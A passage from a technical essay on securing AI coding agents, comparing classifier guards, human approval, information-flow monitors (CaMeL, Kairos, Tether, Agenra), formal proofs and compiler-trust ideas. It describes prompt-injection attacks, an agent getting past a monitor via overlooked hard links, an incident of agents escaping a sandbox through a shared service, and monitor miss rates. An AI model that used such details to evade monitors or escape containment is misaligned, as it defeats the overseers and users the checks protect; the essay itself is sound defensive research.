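Two later sources add to the figures for auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests from before the mode became the default in August. One used synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and helped Anthropic reduce the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts for routine operations, such as cancelling old jobs. Many prompts were vaguely worded, and the targets the user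 had authorised closely resembled others the agent had to leave alone.

| Guard | Test | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Real actions beyond the user's authorisation | 17% | 0.4%, on other traffic |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4%, on other traffic |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Claude Code | Ji and colleagues' prompts, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
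| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond the user's authorisation | 9.7% | 0.9%, on other traffic |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injection, three kinds of attack | 0.7% | 0.9%, on other traffic |

The miss rate evidently depends on the test as much as on the guard. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised. They also tested an earlier version of the classifier, in the spring of 2026. A team can't infer its own risk from any one of these rows.

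Ji and colleagues also counted actions that the classifier didn't check. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. Including these edits raised the miss rate to 81.0 percent. Anthropic exempts them from the check because developers can review them through version control. In Anderson's terms, the check isn't always invoked, so the TCB for harm done by editing project files includes whoever reviews the changes.

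The best result for auto mode comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's models without auto mode, so the classifier had very little left to catch. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 percent, and these attempts weren't fully independent, because they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how the guards would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them.

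Neither company claims its guard is reliable enough to use alone. Trębacz and colleagues write that they don't expect this class of system to provide "deterministic guarantees", and Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

The TCB in *AgentKernel* is not yet minimised and includes two classifiers. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured how well they withstand attack in this role. Other layers reduce the risk that one classifier's failure will spread through the system, but they don't remove it.

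### What the guard sees

A guard can base its decisions only on the information it receives. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps most outside text away from the guard, but the classifier sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

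OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the opposite choice, a Codex reviewer that sees relevant tool results and can run its own read-only checks, although it rarely does. It has more evidence but also reads more text from strangers. Both guards read commands that the working model wrote, which Li and colleagues count among the weaknesses of agents' controls. As with rules in a prompt, the wording of a request can affect the decision.

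The text of a command may not reveal what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the build recipe makes it delete the source code and its history. A guard that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

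To test this, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code that the command ran. Without the report, the approver was strict enough but couldn't see the difference between the twins. It blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, and 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0 and 7.8 percent.

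On SABER, a broader benchmark, 19.7 percent of tasks ended in harm when there was no approval step, compared with 14.8 percent with Claude Code's auto mode and 6.7 percent with Caper. For this comparison, auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version might do better or worse. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the guard.

Caper's threat model lists the approver, the snapshot mechanism and the container as trusted. Better evidence makes the approver more trustworthy, but the approver remains in the TCB, which now also includes the code that observes the command and writes the report.

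### The person who approves

If a person makes the decision instead, that person is in the TCB just as a model would be. A policy might require only that somebody approve each push to a shared repository, and even a careless click would satisfy it. But the team presumably wants to stop every harmful push, which depends on the person noticing each one.

People who review an agent's actions often get too little information to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. Fuller displays, such as a preview of the changed lines, usually come with file edits or plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the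 prompt lacked information the user needed to decide.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of the commands they are asked about, and later put the rate at 97 percent. That doesn't prove the users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. The same users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything automatically. Measuring their attention would require showing them commands they ought to reject.

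Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

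The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual review. But these problems don't easily explain such a large gap.

The study also shows how much the two checks would achieve together. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow from the totals:

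| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the testers to approve each command would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 misses would have been expected. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Multiplying their miss rates would therefore have underestimated the combined miss rate.

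Developers' own accounts also suggest that approval becomes a habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and a survey can't explain the link, but the result gives little support to the idea that awareness alone makes people careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

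Reviewers of finished code may change in a similar way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that agents submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, so improvements in the agents' code may explain some of the extra approvals.

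### When a fallible check is enough

Defenders of these checks can reply with Anthropic's point about its own classifier, that it "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". Many developers would otherwise have no check. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word "python". For these people, a check that misses one dangerous action in six is a great improvement.

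This reply is strongest when a miss by the check doesn't by itself break the policy. If a container already keeps the deployment key away from the agent, a classifier that also looks for attempts to steal the key may stop one that would have exploited a flaw in the container. If the classifier misses an attempt, the attempt still has to get past the container. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that a model's own resistance to manipulation may reduce the burden on other defences but must not be the only defence.

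An added layer must be able to block actions but not permit what another layer forbids. Codex's reviewer doesn't meet this condition because it decides which actions may leave the sandbox. One wrong approval could let the agent change a file outside the workspace, so the reviewer is in the TCB for the policy that forbids this. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate when it replaces a person who answered the same requests, because that person was already in the TCB. But the TCB is larger than it would be with a sandbox that allows no exceptions.

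OpenAI advises users who get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch directory that the agent may write to, which leaves fewer decisions to the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve actions in the "hard deny" categories, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of them.

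For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves, even though it found that testers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Those testers saw the dangerous command among many routine prompts. A person who is asked about only a few important actions may pay more attention, as the 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests. But even early in their sessions, the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so showing fewer prompts is unlikely to be enough. The prompt probably also has to show what the command would do.

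## How do published designs place the model outside?

Models and people both miss forbidden actions, so several research designs use ordinary code with fixed rules to decide which actions to allow. If the code and rules are correct, the policy holds whatever the working model proposes. The code may be an interpreter that runs a plan, a monitor at the edge of a sandbox, or a check in front of each tool.

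### Plans fixed in advance

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, started much of this work. In CaMeL, a language model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls before it sees any outside text. An interpreter runs the program, and a second, quarantined model handles untrusted content such as emails and web pages. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore corrupt a value that the program uses, such as a summary, but can't add a tool call. The interpreter also labels each value and checks the labels against a policy before each call. FIDES similarly labels content by trust and confidentiality. Restricting data by such labels is called information-flow control.

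The interpreter, the policy and the labelling code are in the TCB. The planning model is outside the TCB only with respect to actions the policy forbids. If the model misreads the request and plans a payment to the wrong person, the interpreter makes the payment unless the policy forbids it.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. *Kairos* reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded, against 47.0 percent with no defence. But when nobody was attacking, the agent completed 38.0 percent of tasks, against 82.7 percent with no defence. Nobody was available to approve blocked calls, so CaMeL might do better with a user present. The CaMeL paper reports that it also uses almost three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

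A fixed plan works better for "pay this invoice" than for "fix the failing tests", where the error message determines which file to open next. For this reason, Kairos leaves CaMeL out of AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

### One tool call with its labels

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language for tool calls. In their main example, an agent must send Alice the public fields of a private report, once. Each value has a label (s, C, t), where s is its sensitivity, C is a set of categories such as credentials, and t records whether its source is trusted. When an operation uses two values, the monitor joins their labels:

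(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

The result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, and it is trusted only if both inputs are. The email reaches Alice in six steps:

1. The agent reads the report. The monitor stores it with the label (Confidential, ∅, true) and gives the agent a handle, a name for the stored value.
2. The agent calls Sanitize, a piece of application code that copies the approved fields into a new value labelled (Public, ∅, true). The original report stays Confidential.
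3. A directory lookup returns Alice's record, also labelled (Public, ∅, true). The monitor remembers her address as the only permitted recipient.
4. The model proposes a Send call, with one handle for the body and one for the recipient. The monitor joins the two labels and gets (Public, ∅, true). Only Public data may go to the mail tool, so this check passes. With the original report as the body, the join would be Confidential, and the monitor would refuse the call.
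5. The monitor checks that Sanitize produced the body, that the recipient matches the stored address, and that the user's and the application's permission lists both still allow a send.
6. It deducts the send from both lists and only then calls the mail tool. If the tool fails, the send remains spent.

Shivakumar and colleagues also built this task on CaMeL's policy engine, adding their own code for the recipient, the send limit and approvals. The CaMeL version took 70 lines and the Agenra version 116, including its declarations. But the CaMeL code had 13 branches and nine changeable fields, while the Agenra code had three branches and one changeable field, so the longer version may be easier to review.

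*Agent libOS* applies labels throughout a runtime in which agents can install skills, write new tools and start child agents. The runtime checks whether a process may perform an operation on a resource, given its permissions, task limits and budget. It separately checks whether the data may go to its recipient. A new tool can therefore expand what the agent can request, but not what it may affect or where its data may go. In the main evaluation, which was small, all 33 tasks succeeded with no unauthorised effects or false denials.

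### Holding effects at the boundary

An agent with a shell can write and run a script, and a monitor that sees only named tool calls will miss what the script does. *Kairos* therefore places the monitor outside the agent. The unmodified agent runs in a small virtual machine, connected to the outside only by a shared folder, a network proxy and the user's terminal. Tool calls and scripts both reach the monitor as file operations and network requests.

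For each effect on the outside world, the monitor applies the operator's policy:

- It refuses the effect if an explicit rule forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as a destination or a command, come from a trusted source and the data may go there.
- It defers the effect in every other case.

The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text. It treats a web address as trusted if the address matches one in the user's task or in another trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

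Deferral is useful when a harmless action and the start of an attack look the same. Suppose a guide on the web tells the agent to install a Git hook. The policy can't establish that the hook is safe, but refusing every such file would break many legitimate setups. Kairos saves the hook in a copy of the folder that only the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. If the hook later tries to send out a private key, the monitor refuses the request, and a "decision oracle" can use the attempt as evidence for discarding the hook. The oracle may be a person or a model, and it can't overrule a refusal.

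Confinement depends only on the host, the virtual machine software and the monitor, so the oracle is outside the TCB for that property. It is inside the TCB for any policy that a wrong release would violate.

The AgentDojo results show how much depends on the oracle, which here is GPT-4.1. Progent, also in the table, enforces a tool policy that a model derives from the task.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
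|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing all deferred effects | No measurable change from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

Without the oracle, a model that decides unclear cases, Kairos completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Adding the oracle doubled that number without measurably reducing security on this benchmark. In harmless runs, the written policy by itself released 83 percent of effects, so the oracle decided only a minority.

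Harder tests show more of Kairos's drawbacks. On AgentDyn's 60 open-ended tasks, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 37.8 to 1.7 percent, but the agent completed only 37.1 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5 percent with no defence. Later steps often needed an effect that Kairos was still holding. In AutoDojo, where a model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

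Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request. The oracle raises token use by 17.7 percent in harmless runs and by 33.6 percent under attack.

However, these benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers fed the tool calls to Kairos through an adapter instead of running agents in the virtual machine. The success rates therefore measure how well the policy and the oracle work when given tool names and arguments that the deployed monitor wouldn't see.

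### Working out what a command did

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example in which the same command should be allowed once and refused later. An agent may read a company's inventory and may upload a status report to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. The agent uploads the report, then copies the inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. The second upload would leak the inventory, but a list of permitted commands can't distinguish it from the first.

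Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It then translates the system calls into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. If σ(a) is the label of file a's content and loc(b) is the label of b's folder, copying a to b sets

σ(b) = σ(a) ⊔ loc(b).

The simplified policy allows an upload of b only if its label, σ(b), is Public. After the copy, the report has the inventory's label, Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. Tether applies a command's file changes and held requests if it permits the command, and discards them otherwise.

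The policy engine is written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Sistla and colleagues proved that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of their 24-rule test policy for sequences of any length, including that data marked Secret never enters the agent's context. A language model helped find these proofs, but it is outside the TCB because Lean checks them.

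The proofs cover only abstract actions. The code that infers those actions from system calls is unproved. It is part of the TCB, along with the operating system kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer, the proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

For the evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In some runs, the agent also pursued a harmful side task. They compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5:

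| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace and model every action. Of the other replayable runs, 28.2 percent in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other would have required someone to judge the content. Tether could at least block or ask about many of those that used databases or background processes. The researchers also used a language model to refine the policy, testing the policy on the benchmarks' recorded runs, which probably inflates the result. On LinuxArena alone, auto mode with Tether's policy missed two of 145 harmful runs and blocked fewer harmless ones than Tether did.

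Replays can't show how many tasks a live agent would finish after being blocked. Sistla and colleagues report that tracing slowed their experiments considerably, but give no figure.

### Permissions that run out

Agenra's checks also run in Lean. Shivakumar and colleagues proved, among other things, that the monitor never exceeds a permission's limit and that an argument subject to an origin rule came from the required tool. The TCB still includes the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools, the application's description of each tool, the tools' own behaviour, and Lean's compiler and runtime. The barrier between the agent and the monitor doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent with an unrestricted shell would also need a sandbox.

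Policies are hard to change when their permissions have usage limits. Suppose a policy lists permission to delete B once, then permission to delete A once. Somebody widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, the monitor counts that deletion against the first permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. The wider policy blocks a legitimate task, and it also lets the agent delete A twice.

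Agenra can certify that a revision preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Among 51 revisions that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Certification doesn't establish that a revision is safe. For example, raising the send limit to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second email.

In trials with live models and no guard, fixed attacks made a Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in one of 20. Neither model sent it with Agenra or with a simple hand-written guard. Under attack, Qwen completed its task in five of 20 runs and Hermes in ten of 20, with or without a guard. No injection succeeded against three Claude configurations even without a guard, so those trials showed no benefit from adding one. The monitor is fast, with tasks of three to five calls taking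 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, including the tools but not the model.

### An agent that ignores injections

Proving an agent secure requires a definition of security that permits the agent's ordinary work. Noninterference is too strict because it rules out even a calendar assistant that shares its owner's free times with anyone who requests a meeting.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys outside text. A leak is a pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart, because the same attacker messages produce different observations. The agent is relatively secure if

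every leak of the agent is also a leak of the reference agent.

The attacker may have to send the reference agent different messages to make it leak the same pair. If an injected instruction makes the agent send its owner's calendar, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed. The agent fails if the instruction makes it send a password-reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

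Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools. If the monitor responds to the agent's first read of untrusted content by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, that each injection makes a single call, and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The TCB includes the planner, the program that runs the plan, the monitor and the sources of trusted input. A proof checker has verified the proofs and case studies, which run to about 31,600 lines.

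A fence can prevent the agent from completing its task. An assistant that must read an email and then reply can't reply if the fence has withdrawn its mail tool. The definition doesn't count this as a failure because the reference agent has the same monitor, so even a monitor that refuses everything satisfies the definition.

Relative security can also allow serious leaks. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guess matches a secret. For any two secrets, some guess tells them apart. An injection that reveals the whole secret therefore doesn't let the attacker distinguish any pair of secrets that the reference agent kept indistinguishable, so the agent still counts as relatively secure.

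*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs, could also produce any behaviour that the attacker causes. If an agent is told to pay Bob's latest invoice, an injected instruction to make a second payment violates relative integrity, but an instruction to change the payee doesn't, because an attacker who writes the invoice could have named that payee in it. Relative integrity therefore doesn't guarantee that the right person gets the money.

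These theorems cover agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted data. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because the reference agent would have no fixed plan to follow. An ordinary coding agent chooses each call after reading the previous result, so the theorems don't apply to it.

### Who writes the policy?

Even the strongest proof can't make up for a rule missing from the policy. When Shivakumar and colleagues ran their live trials, their policy didn't yet require the email's body to come from Sanitize. It would have admitted five recorded calls that their handwritten guard rejected. They later added the rule, but the agent could still pass some other text through Sanitize and send that, until a further rule specified the input as well.

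Coding agents need many rules, and the right ones change with the task. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, Linux's mandatory access control system. A language model can write a policy much faster, but this puts the model in the TCB unless somebody checks the policy.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, such a check would have to establish that the user's words and the formal policy agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the system can reach. No program can verify this exactly, because the words are ambiguous. The formal policy also needs lists of the kind Lampson described, such as a list of trusted sites. One proposal is to restrict how people phrase requirements so that translations are easier to check.

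With Tether's proofs, a person can read seven short properties instead of 24 rules with their exceptions, because Lean confirms that the rules guarantee those properties. The person still has to notice if the list is missing a property it needs.

### Labels that spread

A language model mixes everything in its input, and nobody can reliably tell which parts affected the output. The safe assumption is that the output depends on all of them and inherits all their labels. After the model reads a few files and web pages, every value it produces is labeled both secret and untrusted, and a strict policy forbids nearly everything. For example, an agent that has read a paper online could no longer add a summary of it to the user's notes.

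The designs avoid this in different ways, each with its own assumption or cost:

- CaMeL keeps outside text away from the planner, which requires a plan in advance.
- Kairos matches values by their text, which works only if the agent doesn't disguise them.
- Tether passes labels directly from file to file, so that copying a secret file doesn't mark the agent's whole context as secret.
- Agenra relies on the application to declare every input that a tool uses.

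Tether's method can still spread labels too far. A whole-disk search opens secret files even if the agent uses none of their content, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them. Such reads caused 17 of its 74 false alarms.

The position paper suggests measuring how much each input influenced an action, for example by removing the input and checking whether the action changes. Labels could then reflect degrees of influence, which would reduce needless refusals. However, the measurements would be estimates, and the method that produces them would become part of the TCB.

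### What low-level events hide

The semantic gap also affects an outer monitor at the edge of a virtual machine. A monitor in front of named tools can identify which argument of a payment call is the payee, but the outer monitor receives only a network request. *Kairos* describes the two approaches as complementary, because the outer monitor also covers scripts.

If a boundary policy can't express a rule about payees, Kairos has to defer the request to the oracle, which can bring a model back into the decision. The published tests don't measure how often this would happen in a real deployment, because the adapter gave Kairos the tool names. None of the benchmarks includes an attack made entirely of steps that are legitimate on their own.

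### Authorising exceptions

Some tasks require exceptions to the labels. Declassification releases a specified piece of sensitive data, and endorsement lets an agent treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Whoever grants an exception is in the TCB for the policy it relaxes.

A mistaken exception does less damage if it is narrow. *Agent libOS* lets a person release particular data to a particular recipient once. The release covers only the exact versions of the source files, and the data keeps its label, so the next transfer needs a new decision. Similarly, an approval in Agenra no longer applies if the agent changes the approved text or produces an identical copy of it.

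Dongol shows that if a user approves a reply but the monitor records only that one message may go out, an injected call can use up the approval to send something else. Tying the approval to the exact text prevents this. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret equals the approved text, because an injected call with the same text goes out one step early.

Signatures could reduce how often the system has to ask a person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer might justify a less restrictive label, but warns that a signature proves where the documentation came from, not that it is safe. When there is no one to ask, the system must either refuse useful work or let a model decide, as the Kairos results illustrate.

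### Can a capable model break the boundary?

All of these guarantees assume that the trusted code has no flaw the agent can exploit. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find such a flaw, and the OpenAI incident with the shared package service shows that agents can get past real boundaries. Kairos and Tether don't answer this objection, because their threat models exclude escapes from their isolation layers.

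Sistla and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past Tether's monitor in ten tasks, and 40 percent of attacks succeeded against an early version. The design had wrongly trusted the code that infers actions from system calls. That code overlooked hard links (additional names for the same file), among other things. After two revisions, no attack succeeded. The proofs about the policy engine were correct throughout, but they didn't cover the inference code.

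*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that its approach already requires the TCB to withstand attacks by the model itself. When a boundary fails, its designers have overlooked a path, such as a shared service, but that doesn't mean every boundary will fail. The paper adds that people can check explicit rules against a specification. If enforcement works, narrowing the permitted actions also keeps every earlier prohibition in force.

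This is a good reason to build boundaries, since a more capable model is harder to control by training alone, but it is a weaker defence of the boundaries that already exist. Tether relies on the host's general-purpose kernel, and Kairos relies on a host and virtual machine software that nobody has verified as thoroughly as seL4. Defenders can also use capable models to look for flaws and write proofs before deployment, as Sistla and colleagues did. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, so this approach works best when the TCB is small enough to search thoroughly.

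## Can the model stay outside when its product is the code?

A monitor that decides which actions an agent may take can't enforce the policy that merged code does only what the developer asked for, because the agent is allowed to write to the project. If the model is to stay outside the TCB for this policy, something has to check the code it writes. Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models, whenever they ran a program that somebody else had produced.

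### A compiler that hides its own fault

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), describes a change to a compiler that nobody could find by reading source code. A compiler translates the source code people write into a binary the machine runs. The altered compiler added a back door whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete both from the source. Anyone who inspected the compiler's source, found it clean and recompiled it with the altered one would get another altered compiler.

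Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not write entirely yourself, and that no amount of checking source code will protect you. He thought it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. For any policy about what a program does, the TCB therefore includes the compiler's binary and everyone who has ever been able to change it.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect such a change, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source code, and T a second compiler. If c(s, X) is the binary that results from compiling s with X, the method has three steps:

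1. Compile s with A and confirm that c(s, A) = A. If the compiler can't reproduce itself, the later comparison is meaningless.
2. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), has different bytes from A because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as A is supposed to behave.
3. Use c(s, T) to compile s again, and check whether c(s, c(s, T)) = A, bit for bit.

The last step works because two compilers that behave identically produce the same output from the same source. The suspect binary never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it can't influence their result. If the files match, A contains nothing that isn't in its source. If they differ, either somebody has altered A or one of the method's assumptions is false, for example because the compiler's output varies from run to run.

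T can have flaws, as long as it has no hidden change that would affect this result in the same way as the one in A. An attacker would therefore have to subvert two separately developed compilers. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler.

A match shows only that the source and the binary correspond. If the source contains a harmful instruction, so does the binary, and the comparison still succeeds. A coding agent writes source code, so Wheeler's method can't detect harmful instructions the agent puts there, though it can detect those added by a compiler.

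### Small checkers for untrusted producers

An untrusted producer, however large or unpredictable, is harmless if a small trusted checker accepts only correct output.

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, developed this idea for programs that run inside a host such as an operating system kernel. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The exchange then goes as follows:

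1. The producer compiles the program and derives a logical formula from the binary. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
2. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the binary.
3. The host derives the formula again from the binary it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program without further checks.

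The host's check doesn't depend on who the producer is or how the producer found the proof. If somebody alters the binary in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

A proof can be checked mechanically, even though finding it may take great effort. Necula estimated that a simple proof checker would take a couple of pages of code. The host has to trust that checker and its own safety policy, including the code that derives the formula. In one trial, hand-written network filters with proofs ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters written in the restricted language that kernels used to keep such programs safe.

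The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the integers in a list. Its policy requires the function to read only valid memory and to return an integer if it finishes. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy this policy, and so would one that never finished.

Translation validation can check more because it compares one program with another. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed it as an alternative to proving a whole compiler correct. After each run of the compiler, a validator checks that the output correctly implements the input program. Necula's *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* describes a validator for GCC that compares the program before and after each stage of compilation, without help from the compiler. The proof tools that removed GCC from seL4's TCB apply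 the same principle.

A compiler's source program specifies precisely what the binary should do, but a developer's request to a coding agent is rarely that precise. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) suggests using a simple, slow program that is obviously correct as the specification. The model then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, so he has an interest in this approach, but the reasoning is the same as for compilers.

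### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of integers. Call the input a and the output b = (b₁, …, bₘ). An obvious specification is that the output is sorted:

b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₘ.

This specification is too weak. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, and so does one that always returns (1, 2, 3). A correctly working proof checker would accept a valid proof for either function.

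The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and even that needs care. If the input is (3, 1, 3), the output (1, 3) contains the same values but has lost a 3. The function must preserve how often each number occurs, so for every integer v,

count(v, b) = count(v, a).

Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input, because the counts determine which numbers appear and the ordering determines where they go. If its proof is valid, even a hostile model has no influence over the returned list.

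These formulas may still leave some choices to the model. The function must finish, and it mustn't write a file or send the list to another computer. If the function sorts customer records by age, two customers of the same age can appear in either order, and the developer may care which comes first. The formulas also don't limit running time, so they allow a function that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers.

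The same weakness can appear in real software. De Moura reports that Claude converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean and proved, for data of up to about a gigabyte, that

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

A later version of the theorem, in a talk by Lean (2026), replaces the fixed limit with one that the caller chooses. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, so it doesn't by itself establish that the output is in the zlib format or smaller than the input. The Lean version also passed the original library's test suite, which is separate evidence that it behaves like zlib.

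### What a proof leaves in the TCB

If a checker accepts the model's proof that its function meets the full sorting specification, the model is outside the TCB for the policy that the function returns a correctly sorted list. Several other parts remain inside:

- the specification, and whoever decided that it expresses the request
- the proof checker
- the compiler and the language's runtime, which is the supporting code that manages memory and files while the program runs
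- the hardware and the operating system

The agent also must not be able to alter the specification or the checker, or to merge code that the checker hasn't accepted. De Moura argues that verification must be separate from the AI that writes the code, and that a vendor who supplies both has a conflict of interest.

He wants a proof checker of a few thousand lines, small enough to audit completely, with independent versions as cross-checks. Lean's checker, called its kernel, already has independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself. But in a July 2026 release note, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a fault that had let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. In September, Lean fixed three more faults that allowed proofs of false statements, two in the kernel and one in the runtime, and added further defensive checks. A researcher at OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal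 models.

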